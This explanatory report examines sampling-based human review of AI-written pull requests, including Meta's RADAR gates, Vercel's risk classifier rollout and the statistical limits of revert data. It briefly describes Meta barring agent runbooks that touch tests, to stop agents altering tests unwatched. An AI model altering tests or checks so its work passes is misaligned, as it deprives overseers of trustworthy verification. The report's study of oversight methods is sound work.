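# Sampling-Based Human Review of AI-Written Pull Requests

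## Why people cannot read every AI-written change

In sampling-based human review, automated checks approve low-risk software changes on their own, and people later read a sample of the approved changes. In ordinary code review, a colleague of the author reads each change before it takes effect. Some companies have moved towards sampling because AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, now write code faster than colleagues can read it.

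Code review grew out of code inspection, a heavier practice in which teams held formal meetings and gave people roles such as moderator. Modern review is lighter and runs through the tools that store the code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) explain that review helps teams find defects and spreads knowledge of the system among their members. They describe a sharp split over whether humans should still review code. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans", while guidelines from OWASP, a group that publishes security advice, and from the Debian operating-system project require a human reviewer for every change. Sampling, in which people review only some changes, falls between these positions.

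### The life of a pull request

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to make the checkout page refuse expired discount codes. The agent edits a few files in a separate copy of the codebase, the shared code from which the company builds its product. It also writes tests, small programs that run the new code and check that it gives the expected result. When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request (PR), a set of proposed code changes that it submits for checking before they join the codebase. Meta calls this a diff.

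Opening the PR starts a series of automated checks. The company's servers build the software with the change and run all the tests, while other tools scan for known kinds of mistake, such as a password left in the code. A language model may then read the change and comment on it. At Anthropic, several review agents read each PR, each checking for one narrow concern, according to the company's deputy security chief, Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. An automated check, or a set of them, is a gate if it decides whether a change may merge, must be fixed or must go to a person, so a model that only leaves comments is not a gate.

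The next step is human approval. The author or a tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines, comment on them and wait for the author (or the author's agent) to revise. This can repeat several times before a reviewer accepts or rejects the change. An accepted change can then be merged into the shared codebase. A change that merges after passing only the gates, with no human approval, is called an auto-approved change.

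Many companies release merged code in stages, first to a small share of servers or customers (a canary release), while engineers watch error logs and other measurements. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes this as routine at the company. If something breaks, engineers can roll the running service back to its previous version. They can also revert the change, which undoes the merge, and companies often count a revert as a sign that the change was faulty.

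Suppose the agent's code compares a discount's expiry date with the server's clock and ignores the customer's time zone, so some customers lose their discount hours early. The tests pass because they all assume a single time zone. This fault is a blocking defect, which means a careful reviewer who noticed it would have refused the merge. The escape rate is the share of auto-approved changes that contain a blocking defect. It is unknown because nobody has read those changes, so reviewers read a sample to estimate it.

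If the gates approve 10,000 changes in a month, those changes are the population, the whole group the company wants to know about. The escape rate is the number of approved changes that contain a blocking defect divided by the size of the population, so 200 defective changes would make it 2%. A random sample is selected by chance, and in its simplest form every change is equally likely to be selected. Reviewers who read a random sample of 500 changes (a sampling fraction of 5%) would find 10 defective ones on average, if they missed nothing. By chance, they would often find 7 or 13 instead, and would estimate the escape rate at 1.4% or 2.6%. Changes that people open because they look odd, or because something has just broken, are not a random sample, however many there are, because the reason for opening them is related to the chance of finding a defect.

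### How short review capacity is

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review kept pace with new code in the past by luck. Writing code was slower than reading it, so experienced engineers could keep up with what their junior colleagues produced, and nobody had to plan for review capacity. Agents now write code faster than people can read it, and human reading speed has not changed.

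Meta reports that over one year, the number of significant lines of code in each PR merged by a person rose by 105.9%, and the number of PRs per developer per month rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth in PRs to agents. Multiplying the two increases (2.059 × 1.51) suggests that each developer now sends out about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier, though this estimate is rough because the line count covers only PRs that people merged. Over the same period, the share of PRs reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of PRs waiting. Adams and colleagues cite these trends as the reason for building RADAR, Meta's system for approving low-risk changes automatically. They therefore had a reason to emphasize the problem, but a backlog of thousands of PRs is still good evidence that it was real.

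Anthropic's growth is far steeper. The company disclosed in an amended securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average, according to *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there in August, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). Lines of code are a poor measure of reading effort, but they give a rough sense of the scale. If a colleague once needed 20 minutes to read an engineer's daily output, 45 times as much would take 15 hours. Even if half of it needed no reading, the rest would fill a working day. Clinton recalls that once most developers were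 running several agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review. Anthropic now reserves human review for regulated or critical code, and people check a sample of the automated approvals.

These two companies are unusual, but the complaint is common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI review tools paid for the survey, which is a reason to give its results less weight.

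The vendor's remedy is to let AI do the reading. Newman and colleagues checked whether reviewers who do this feel less swamped. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and they studied a large multinational software company where nearly everyone has access to AI tools. They interviewed 24 developers, mostly chosen for their heavy review loads, then surveyed a random selection of staff in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. Since AI-assisted writing began, 56% had found it harder to keep up with the volume and 22% had found it easier.

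AI review was already close to universal there. Of the respondents, 82% had used it and 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a PR. Newman and colleagues tested four measures of use and exposure, and none was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty (a correlation of 0.16), and the interviews suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they are already overloaded. The tools may still help, since most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), and they might have been worse off without it. The result does weaken the case that buying an AI reviewer would end the shortage, although the survey measures how people feel about their load, at one company, with a response rate of 9%.

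Reviews had also become less thorough. In the survey, 35% of respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. 47% thought this had become more common, while 19% thought it had become rarer. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

Self-reports can mislead, so it helps to have records of what reviewers did. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The two Harvard economists exploit the fact that firms took up AI tools at different times: they compare how each firm changed after adoption with how firms that had not yet adopted changed over the same months. The comparison is fair if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. In the August 2026 version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, agents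 raised lines of code by 30% and PRs by 23%, while finished work showed no statistically significant increase. The revision of 14 November covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, sets out its main estimates:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| PRs | +35.7% |
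| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Much of the extra code therefore went into a queue, but reviewers were reading the changes that reached them. They took longer over each change and commented more, and bug reports did not rise. Woodruff, a software writer who had argued two days earlier that most teams end up rubber-stamping, withdrew the claim after seeing these numbers.

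This affects how strongly one can claim that people "cannot" read everything. People at these firms apparently still do most of the reviewing, but the work is delayed as a result. Firms can offset part of the delay by moving staff to review, and they did: Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Moving staff can only help so much, because in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code, and a company cannot hire people with that familiarity. Woodruff also cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports is very different from a count of outages.

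The paper also shows a large financial incentive not to read every change. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Any manager who believes even a fraction of that difference will want a way to avoid waiting for review.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared PRs that people wrote with an agent's help against PRs that people wrote alone, in the same open-source projects over the same period. Among merged PRs, 79% of those co-written with AI had no comments or reviews from anyone except bots and the person who opened the PR, compared with 19.8% of those written by people alone.

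The paper's best-known figure is that approximately 80% of AI-co-authored PRs from contributors without prior code ownership merged without explicit review. Gao and colleagues' own counts give a higher share, 87% (11,817 of 13,618). Contributors fell into this group if the researchers could trace no existing line of the project to them when the project's AI-assisted PRs began. In PRs without AI, by contrast, these newcomers received the most feedback.

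This is less alarming than it sounds, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting, which leaves the same record as merging it unread. Gao and colleagues also suspect that many of these PRs were easy jobs. Of the 4,751 merged PRs that bot accounts opened, only 83 had no human feedback. The other PRs merged without feedback were opened under a person's name.

It is also uncertain whether agents are to blame for lighter review. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects and compared them with 228 developers from projects without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. If this is right, wider changes in how people develop software explain some of the decline, and requiring a human to approve every change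 may provide less scrutiny than it appears to, with or without agents.

### The argument for sampling

Teams with too much to read already read selectively. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% of respondents had become pickier about what they focus on within a PR, and 36% judged a PR's risk to decide how much attention to give it. But deadlines and fatigue also affect these informal choices, and the team gets no estimate of what it missed. Advocates of sampling want to make the selection deliberate. Under their proposal, gates approve the low-risk changes, reviewers properly read a random sample of them, and the organisation uses the findings to correct the gates. The case for sampling rests on five premises, each tested in the sections that follow.

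1. People cannot review every change well. If they could, approving changes without a human reader would give up protection for nothing but speed.
2. It is possible to judge a change's risk before it merges, well enough that the dangerous changes still go to a person.
3. Reviewers recognise the defects in the changes they sample. A defect that a reviewer reads past counts as a sound change and makes the escape rate look lower than it is.
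4. The sample represents the rest, so that the rate of defects among the changes people read is a fair guide to the rate among those they did not.
5. Findings change the gates in time, before many more changes with the same kind of fault have merged and reached users.

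## Sorting changes by risk

A company first has to decide which changes the gates can approve and which need human review. It usually sorts changes into tiers, and every change in a tier gets the same depth of review. In a simple scheme, a low-tier change merges once it passes the gates, a middle-tier change needs one reviewer, and a high-tier change needs a reviewer who knows that part of the system well.

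### What counts as risk

The risk of a change is the probability that it will cause harm multiplied by the size of the harm. A change with a 1% chance of a $200,000 loss has an expected loss of $2,000. A change with a 20% chance of a $500 loss has an expected loss of only $100, although it is 20 times as likely to go wrong.

Short changes can be very risky. Suppose an agent edits one line of a permissions file, and a reporting tool that could read only one customer's records can now read every customer's. The tool still works and the tests still pass. The mistake may cause no harm for months, but if someone exploits it, the company has leaked its customers' data.

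*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) gives the example of a twelve-line database migration, a script that changes the structure of a live database. The migration adds an index, which speeds up searches, to a table of 50 million rows. The database may block all writes to the table while it builds the index. Some databases can build an index without blocking writes if the engineer asks for it, so whether the migration is harmless may depend on a single keyword.

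North contrasts this with a 3,000-line PR in which a program has regenerated an API client, the code one piece of software uses to call another. North puts the risk at "nothing", which is slightly too low, since the new version may have dropped something that other code relies on. But nobody wrote those lines by hand, the compiler will catch many mismatches, and a gate can rerun the generator to check that it produces the same 3,000 lines. Ranking by line count would put the regenerated client first and the permission change last, which is nearly the reverse of the right order.

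The difficulty of a change is also a poor guide to its risk. A complicated sorting routine for an internal report may take an hour to understand and do no harm if it is wrong, while anyone can read the permission change in ten seconds, even though a mistake there could do more damage.

Companies often measure only one part of risk, either the likelihood of harm or its size. Rootly, which makes incident management software, labels every PR by how much harm it would do if it broke, which engineers call the blast radius, according to Rootly's *Why we got rid of our small PR rule*. A 3,000-line PR gets a low label if it changes no shared interfaces, reaches internal users first and sits behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off for chosen users. Such a PR may well contain a bug, but the bug would affect few people and engineers could switch the feature off. Meta's risk score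 instead predicts how likely a change is to cause a serious incident, but does not distinguish a bad incident from a catastrophic one.

### Predicting effort is not predicting harm

Several recent models predict how much work an agent's PR will make for its reviewers, which researchers can easily estimate by counting comments. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) used 33,707 PRs that agents opened in open-source projects. They added up the reviews and comments on each PR and called the top fifth high-effort. Their model uses only what is known when the PR opens, such as file types and the number of added lines. Given one high-effort PR and one that isn't, it ranks the high-effort one higher 96% of the time (an AUC of 0.96). Maintainers who read only the 20% of PRs with the highest predicted effort would see 69% of the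 high-effort ones.

Much of this performance comes from the length of the change. A model given only the number of changed lines reached 0.93 on the same test. On projects absent from the training data, the full model fell to 0.83 and the length-only model to 0.65.

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) used models that predicted very well whether maintainers would accept a PR. The models were less accurate for the number of comments and the time to merge, which seem to depend heavily on who is available and how the project works. The researchers recommend using such models only as advice.

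None of these outcomes measures harm. If a maintainer merges the one-line permission change within a minute and without comment, it enters the data as an accepted PR that took little effort. A company that auto-approved changes with low predicted effort would let it through. Dao and colleagues leave models that could catch "subtle logic bugs" to future work. Their model could help a maintainer plan the week, but its predictions don't justify skipping review.

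### The dispute over size

Engineering teams have long asked for small PRs. InfoQ's *Rootly Drops Small PR Rule as Agentic AI Changes Code Review Economics* (2026) reports that Rootly dropped its rule because agents now generate most of its code. North agrees that a PR's length is a very poor guide to its risk. The AI reviewers at Rewind, the backup company whose system North describes, do refuse PRs above about 10,000 lines, but on the grounds that no reviewer, human or machine, can usefully keep track of that much code at once.

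*AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, argues for the older view that shipping small batches minimises risk, because engineers can spot a problem more easily and undo it while they still remember what they did. Intercom and Rootly both want to be able to undo mistakes quickly, but Rootly relies on feature flags and Intercom on small changes. A company without good feature flags therefore has more reason to keep its PRs small.

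In data on past incidents, the size of a change is a modest predictor of risk. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, modelled which changes at Meta caused outages. By far the strongest predictor was whether the change touched a file that an earlier outage-causing change had also touched. It scored 488 on their measure of how much each predictor improves the model. Whether the code belonged to a core service scored 91, and the number of lines changed scored 80, with longer changes riskier on average.

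Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, found size even less useful at Amazon Prime Video. They trained a classifier on 2,980 changes, 149 of which engineers had linked to incidents. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of risky changes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The full model scored 0.846. Without measures of volume, such as lines added and files changed, it scored 0.848, a difference easily explained by chance. It scored 0.565 with only the volume measures and 0.809 with only measures of the code's structure, such as how deeply conditions are nested.

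The length of a PR therefore helps somewhat in predicting whether it will cause harm, though better measures already capture most of that information. Length helps very little in predicting how severe the harm would be. Capping the length of PRs makes sense because reviewers need to be able to read them, but being short is not enough to put a PR in the low-risk tier.

### Four ways to assign a tier

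A company can assign tiers using fixed rules on file paths, a learned risk score, a language model's reading of the change, or the track record of the agent that wrote it or of that type of task. Many systems combine several of these.

Path rules are the simplest way to sort changes by risk. They list sensitive folders, such as those holding login or payment code, and a person reviews any change to a file in them. The rules are easy to audit and work from the first day, even for a kind of disaster that has never happened and so appears in no data. Rewind's rules always require human review for changes to authentication, secrets, encryption and who may approve future changes. An AI proposed the list for each repository, and people then corrected it.

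The weakness of path-based rules is that a path shows where a change is but not what it does. A change that only edits comments is harmless even in the most dangerous file. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* similarly criticizes rules on its code-hosting platform for treating a safe refactor of 50 files like a three-line change to critical login code. Rules based on the text of a change can be just as imprecise. At Unblocked, which makes an AI review tool, a rule gave the highest risk label to any migration containing the command ALTER, including one that only added an optional, empty column.

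Mockus and colleagues measured how well path rules work. Meta used to freeze risky code during holidays, and experts in each area listed the paths they considered dangerous. On past data, these lists would have stopped 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of outages. Stopping the same share of changes at random would have caught about 27.3% of outages, so the experts did only somewhat better than chance. A statistical model of file risk caught 56% while stopping the same number of changes, and a model of the whole change caught 60.8%. This comparison counts every outage equally, so the experts' lists may catch a larger share of the worst outages.

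A learned risk score starts from a record of which past changes caused incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta built one from a language model. Meta trained the model on past changes to predict a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it had not. The score for a new change is the probability that the model assigns to a 1. The company then picks a threshold. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a later version, in which a score above the threshold can lead to a block, a further review or a warning.

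The score can rank changes by risk, but it is not the actual probability of an incident. Incidents are so rare that Abreu and colleagues removed harmless changes from the training data until one in six of the remaining changes had caused an incident. In the test data, 305 of about 181,000 changes (0.17%) had caused one. The test changes dated from July to October 2023 and were all later than the training data, as they would be in real use. When the model flagged the riskiest 10% of changes, it caught 42.3% of those that caused incidents, compared with 27.9% for the simpler statistical model then in production. When it flagged the riskiest half, it caught 88.5%.

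Meta (2025) lists 19 uses for its risk tools and says they help even though they capture risk only "imperfectly and at a statistical level". During one event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, with little effect on the running services.

A language model can also recognise an edit to comments or a harmless migration from a prompt alone, without such training. The classifier in Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* is meant to separate changes that need human judgment, such as edits to login code, from routine ones, such as documentation fixes. At Rewind, more than a dozen AI reviewers each look for one kind of problem and give each finding a severity and a confidence. Ordinary code then uses the findings to assign the PR a tier, so engineers can trace why it received its label. This last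 step is predictable, but the findings come from models and could differ between runs.

Prompted models have done worse than trained ones where researchers have compared them. Kurup and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the change, its description, the measurements that the classifier used and six labelled examples. The model caught 78% of the risky changes, about as many as the trained classifier, but only 16% of the changes it flagged were risky, compared with 93% for the classifier. By these figures, the prompted model flagged about a quarter of all changes and the classifier about 4%. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025 and current models are much stronger, so the gap may have narrowed. The classifier's result may also be overstated, because Kurup and colleagues did not hold back later changes for testing, as Meta did.

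GitLab's design combines fixed rules with a language model's assessment of the change. The rules set a minimum risk level for sensitive areas, with login code always at least high risk and payment code always critical. The change gets the higher of the two levels, so a mistaken assessment cannot lower the level of a payment change. For now, the level is only information for reviewers. The model assesses the change once, when the PR opens or becomes ready for review, and does not reassess it after later edits. A company that used such a level to decide merges would have to fix this, since an agent could receive a low level and then add more code.

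Track record is the least developed of the four, and GitLab lists it as a future addition. If an agent has removed unused code 500 times without trouble, the next removal is probably safe too. But when harm is rare, a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. At the 0.17% incident rate in Meta's test data, a task type of average risk would have an 84% chance of going 100 changes without an incident (0.9983^100). The record also leaves out faults that nobody noticed.

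### How RADAR sorts changes at Meta

Meta's RADAR uses all four methods. It first checks where a change came from, and Adams and colleagues describe four sources. Some changes come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit across many files. A deterministic codemod follows fixed rules, while an AI codemod has a language model write each edit. Others come from RACER, a Meta tool that gives an agent a standard task. Each type of task has a runbook, a prepared prompt with instructions for, say, removing dead code. The remaining changes have human authors, who may have used AI.

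| Source of the change | Who reads it before the merge | Risk-score threshold | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic codemod | Nobody; people approve the codemod once | None | Standard exclusions |
| AI codemod | Language model | Safest 20% by default | People vet the codemod's configuration |
| RACER runbook | Language model | Safest 20%, or safest 50% for runbooks on an approved list | 60-day record, daily cap, list of banned runbooks |
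| Human author | Language model | Safest 5% by default | Author's role, on-call team, banned files and phrases |

To qualify, a runbook must have caused no production incidents over the previous 60 days, and engineers must rarely have reverted or rejected its changes in that time. It must also have merged a minimum number of changes; three clean merges are not enough. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas, along with any whose name contains certain words, such as "test". It does not want agents altering tests without a person watching. Of two runbooks that make identical edits, one can qualify while the other does not because engineers have often reverted its changes.

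A change from an AI codemod or an eligible runbook must then pass three checks. First, fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law and anything that already requires an extra review. Second, the change's risk score must be below the threshold for its source. Third, a language model reads the change and sorts each part of it into categories. Safe categories include dead-code removal, formatting, added logging and new tests, while warning signs include logic errors, security holes and large structural changes. To pass, every part must be placed in a safe category with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and a single warning sign sends the change to a person.

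Approved changes from bots merge after a delay that each team can set, and a person can reject them before then. Each runbook has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which keeps it from flooding the queue and limits the damage if it starts producing faulty changes. A cap of 2,000 could still allow 6,000 faulty changes if nobody notices for three days.

Human authors get a more cautious version. If their change passes the rules, the score and the language model, they can merge it at once with deferred review, meaning a colleague reads it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a change that meets them needs no human review before or after the merge.

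Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. Adams and colleagues report that one organisation loosened its threshold for bots so far that it effectively bypassed the risk score and relied on the language model. Elsewhere, they list the same organisation as using the 20% and 50% thresholds, so it is hard to tell how much the sorting depends on the risk score in practice.

### What Meta reports about RADAR

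RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Experts at Meta also reviewed the incidents and appear to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the footnote reporting this is unclear.

RADAR selects the safest changes, so low rates are expected if the sorting works. They do not show that the same changes would have done no better with a human reviewer. The rates also divide by all reviewed changes, including about 200,000 that RADAR did not merge. If every revert and incident came from changes that RADAR merged itself, those changes would have a little over half the revert rate of other changes, instead of one third, and about one thirty-first of the incident rate.

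Meta relaxed the threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th, so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of the safest quarter. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes. They conclude that relaxing the threshold let more changes through without making them less safe, and that companies can loosen strict thresholds gradually as they gain confidence.

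Readers cannot check this from the published numbers. The paper gives no approval rate from before the relaxation, so the size of the increase is unknown. The revert and incident rates combine changes from before and after the relaxation. The paper also gives no separate rates for the changes that matter most here, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which qualified only because of the relaxation. Even if these were several times as likely to cause an incident as the safest quarter, the overall incident rate could still look excellent.

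The paper acknowledges many of its limits. Changes were not randomly assigned to RADAR, and the rules, the models and the mix of changes all shifted during the rollout, some possibly at the same time as the threshold. Engineers may fix a fault without declaring an incident, or revert a sound change as a precaution. When several changes merge close together, it can be unclear which one caused a problem. Meta also has one large shared codebase, extensive automated tests and staged releases, so a company with weaker tests should not expect the same results. Adams and colleagues leave the study of escape rates to future work.

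The paper shows that a very large company can run such a system on hundreds of thousands of changes without an obvious disaster, and that the changes RADAR reviews lead to far fewer incidents than the rest.

### What remains in the low tier

To explain the risk score, Adams and colleagues give an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes then contain the remaining 40% of incident-causing changes. An unflagged change is therefore 0.44 times as likely to cause an incident as the average change (40 divided by 90), and a flagged one is 6 times as likely (60 divided by 10).

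At the 0.17% incident rate from Meta's test data, 170 of 100,000 changes would cause incidents. The score would flag 10,000 changes, including 102 of the harmful ones. The other 68 would be among the 90,000 changes it didn't flag.

The same division works for the measured results:

| Method | Changes flagged | Harmful changes caught | Rate among unflagged changes (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
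| Meta's illustrative example | 10% | 60% | 0.44 |
| Language-model score (Abreu and colleagues) | 10% | 42.3% | 0.64 |
| Language-model score (Abreu and colleagues) | 50% | 88.5% | 0.23 |
| Experts' path lists (Mockus and colleagues) | 27.3% | 38% | 0.85 |
| Model of the whole change (Mockus and colleagues) | 27.3% | 60.8% | 0.54 |

A company can make the low tier safer by flagging more changes, but people then have more to read. Even if it flags the half of all changes with the highest risk scores, 11.5% of the harmful changes remain in the other half. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, that was about 35 incidents in three months. RADAR's other checks should remove some of these, but nobody has published how many.

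People can correct the sorting of high-risk changes, because a reviewer who takes another look can find out whether a high score was a false alarm. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues ran a randomised trial at Meta on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. Half received the usual review. The other half also got an extra recommended reviewer and a warning that the change's author could bypass by giving a reason. In this group, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. Changes were also 9.6% more likely to end up below the high-risk threshold, although authors might lower a score without making the code safer. The trial did not measure incidents, but it does show that changes with high scores get another look.

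A change with a low score gets no such second look. If the gates put a dangerous change in the low tier, it merges, and the company learns of the mistake only if something visibly breaks. The mistake can also affect later scores, because a harmful change that nobody traced to an incident goes into the next round of training as a safe example. If the company set its thresholds from samples of the low tier, they would not depend on incidents.

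The expired-discount change from the online shop could easily be classed as low-risk because it is short, touches no login or payment code, and passes its tests. Most of the customers who lose their discount early never complain. No incident report mentions the change, so the fault stays in the code until someone reads it.

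## What reverts and incidents show about changes nobody reviewed

Any company that lets gates approve changes soon has a record of how those changes turned out. Engineers revert some, roll back releases because of others, and write incident reports when something breaks badly. If the record shows that the changes do no harm, paying people to read a sample of them looks like a waste.

### The case for relying on outcomes

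Outcome data takes little extra work to collect, because the company's tools already log reverts and rollbacks for every change. Suppose one auto-approved change in 10,000 takes the website down. A 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing that change, but people will notice the outage. Outcomes also don't depend on the judgement of reviewers, who object to harmless code and miss harmful faults, some of which appear only under real traffic.

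Ordinary review may also protect less than people assume. Vercel, a web-hosting company, found that people had approved more than half of the PRs in its largest repository without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Intercom points out that people had approved every product change that caused an outage there, though this is weak evidence because people presumably approved nearly all the harmless changes too. If reviews of low-risk changes rarely catch anything, a company should be able to stop requiring them without a rise in reverts.

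### Vercel's rollout

Vercel stopped requiring a person to approve every PR in the repository that holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboard. The repository receives over 400 PRs a week. When every PR needed approval, the average one took 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review.

A language model now reads each change with its title and description and labels it HIGH or LOW risk. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers styling, tests, documentation, refactors and features behind a switched-off flag. The model must quote lines from the change before labeling it, which is meant to stop the model from judging by the title. Two fixed rules override the model. A PR that changes 100 or more files is always HIGH, and files with designated owners always need a human review.

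Vercel tuned the model to err towards HIGH. The model gave that label to 93% of PRs that affected data integrity and 92% of those that affected security, but to fewer than 1% of styling and documentation PRs. About one security PR in twelve therefore got a LOW label, although some of these may still have gone to a person under the rule on owned files.

The rollout had three phases. The classifier first ran in shadow mode, which recorded its verdicts without acting on them. For about three weeks, the team compared the labels with its own judgement and rewrote the prompt, until the labels were accurate enough. In the second phase, the agent posted each label with its reasoning and a link engineers could click to dispute it. In the third phase, the agent approved LOW changes itself. Engineers could still ask for a review but no longer had to wait for one.

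Vercel decided beforehand to end the experiment if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks a week (each three times the usual level), or if a team turned against it. Setting such rules in advance is good practice, because people are tempted to explain away bad results once a project is under way. The revert limit was loose, though. If it applied only to the auto-approved changes, engineers could have reverted 34 of them without reaching it. Vercel also mentions a stricter safety threshold of 1%.

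Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 (0.39%) of the 513 that were reviewed. Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of them to an auto-approved change. Only one rollback involved an incident, which was caused by a change to the code that redirects visitors between pages. The classifier had labelled that change HIGH, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

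These are good results, but the difference between 0 and 2 reverts means little. If skipping review had no effect and the two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 changes, both would land in the reviewed group 19% of the time. Vercel claims only that skipping review made no measurable difference, and puts the upper bound on the revert rate of the skipped changes at 0.6%. The redirect incident shows that a person can approve a change that a model has flagged, but it is a single case involving a high-risk change.

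The rollout may have helped in a way this comparison leaves out. Reviewers' load fell from 13 PRs a week to just over 5, and large high-risk PRs got their first review after 9 hours instead of almost 25. Reviewers also raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk PRs, up from 6.3%. If that increase reflects real problems, automatically approving the easy changes made the high-risk ones safer.

### Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed

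Vercel calls the 513 reviewed changes a control group. They make up 43% of the low-risk changes, the same share that Vercel says received voluntary reviews. The reviewed and unreviewed groups therefore differ in more than the review itself, because somebody wanted a review for the 513 changes but not for the other 671.

Engineers are more likely to ask a colleague to review a change when they feel unsure about it. Suppose a company has 10,000 low-risk changes, of which 2,000 are awkward and 8,000 are simple. Without review, engineers would revert 2% of the awkward changes and 0.1% of the simple ones, and review halves both rates. They ask for review on all the awkward changes and on 2,000 simple ones. The reviewed group then has 21 reverts in 4,000 changes (0.53%), and the unreviewed group has 6 in 6,000 (0.1%). The revert rate is about five times as high in the reviewed group, even though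 review halved the risk of each change in it.

Test Double reports that developers at BridgeCare, which made review optional, skipped it only for small, predictable changes and could point to no bug that a required review would have stopped. At Vercel, the choice of whether to review a change may have depended less on risk, since some teams like reviews for collaboration and sharing knowledge. The published figures don't show how large the bias is.

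The reviews were also thin. Of the voluntary ones, 70% produced no comments, so only about 150 of the 513 changes drew any written response. The comparison tests whether the reviewing that Vercel engineers normally do prevents reverts, and a more careful reviewer might have found more problems.

A group of changes can have no reverts and still contain faults that a reviewer would have caught. Vercel's data allows a rough estimate of how many. Reviewers formally requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk PRs. If this is a share of all 1,184, as the revert rate listed beside it appears to be, it comes to about 11 PRs, or 2% of those that anyone reviewed. At the same rate, about 14 of the 671 unreviewed PRs would have contained something that a reviewer wanted fixed. The true number is probably lower, because the unreviewed changes were probably simpler and not every request concerns a blocking defect.

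### What other companies report

Automated gates approve just over 19% of Intercom's PRs without a human reviewer. A pilot of more than 100 such PRs ended without a revert. In the first four weeks of wider use, the company's review agent approved 497 PRs written by Claude. Intercom gives no revert rate for those PRs.

Intercom reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-authored backend changes and 5.39% of human-authored ones. On the frontend, the rates were 0.22% and 2%. Intercom takes this to show that code its automated pipeline reviewed and approved does far better than code people wrote and approved.

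The figures compare changes by author, but most AI-written code at Intercom still had a human reviewer. Agents drive about 93% of its PRs, and gates approve about 19%. Even if agents wrote every auto-approved PR, people still approved about four-fifths of the agent-driven ones (74 of 93 percentage points). If the revert rates come from a period with a similar mix, the low rate mostly describes changes that a person reviewed. The human-authored changes are also an odd comparison group, because engineers who hand 93% of their work to agents may well keep the hardest or most urgent 7% for themselves.

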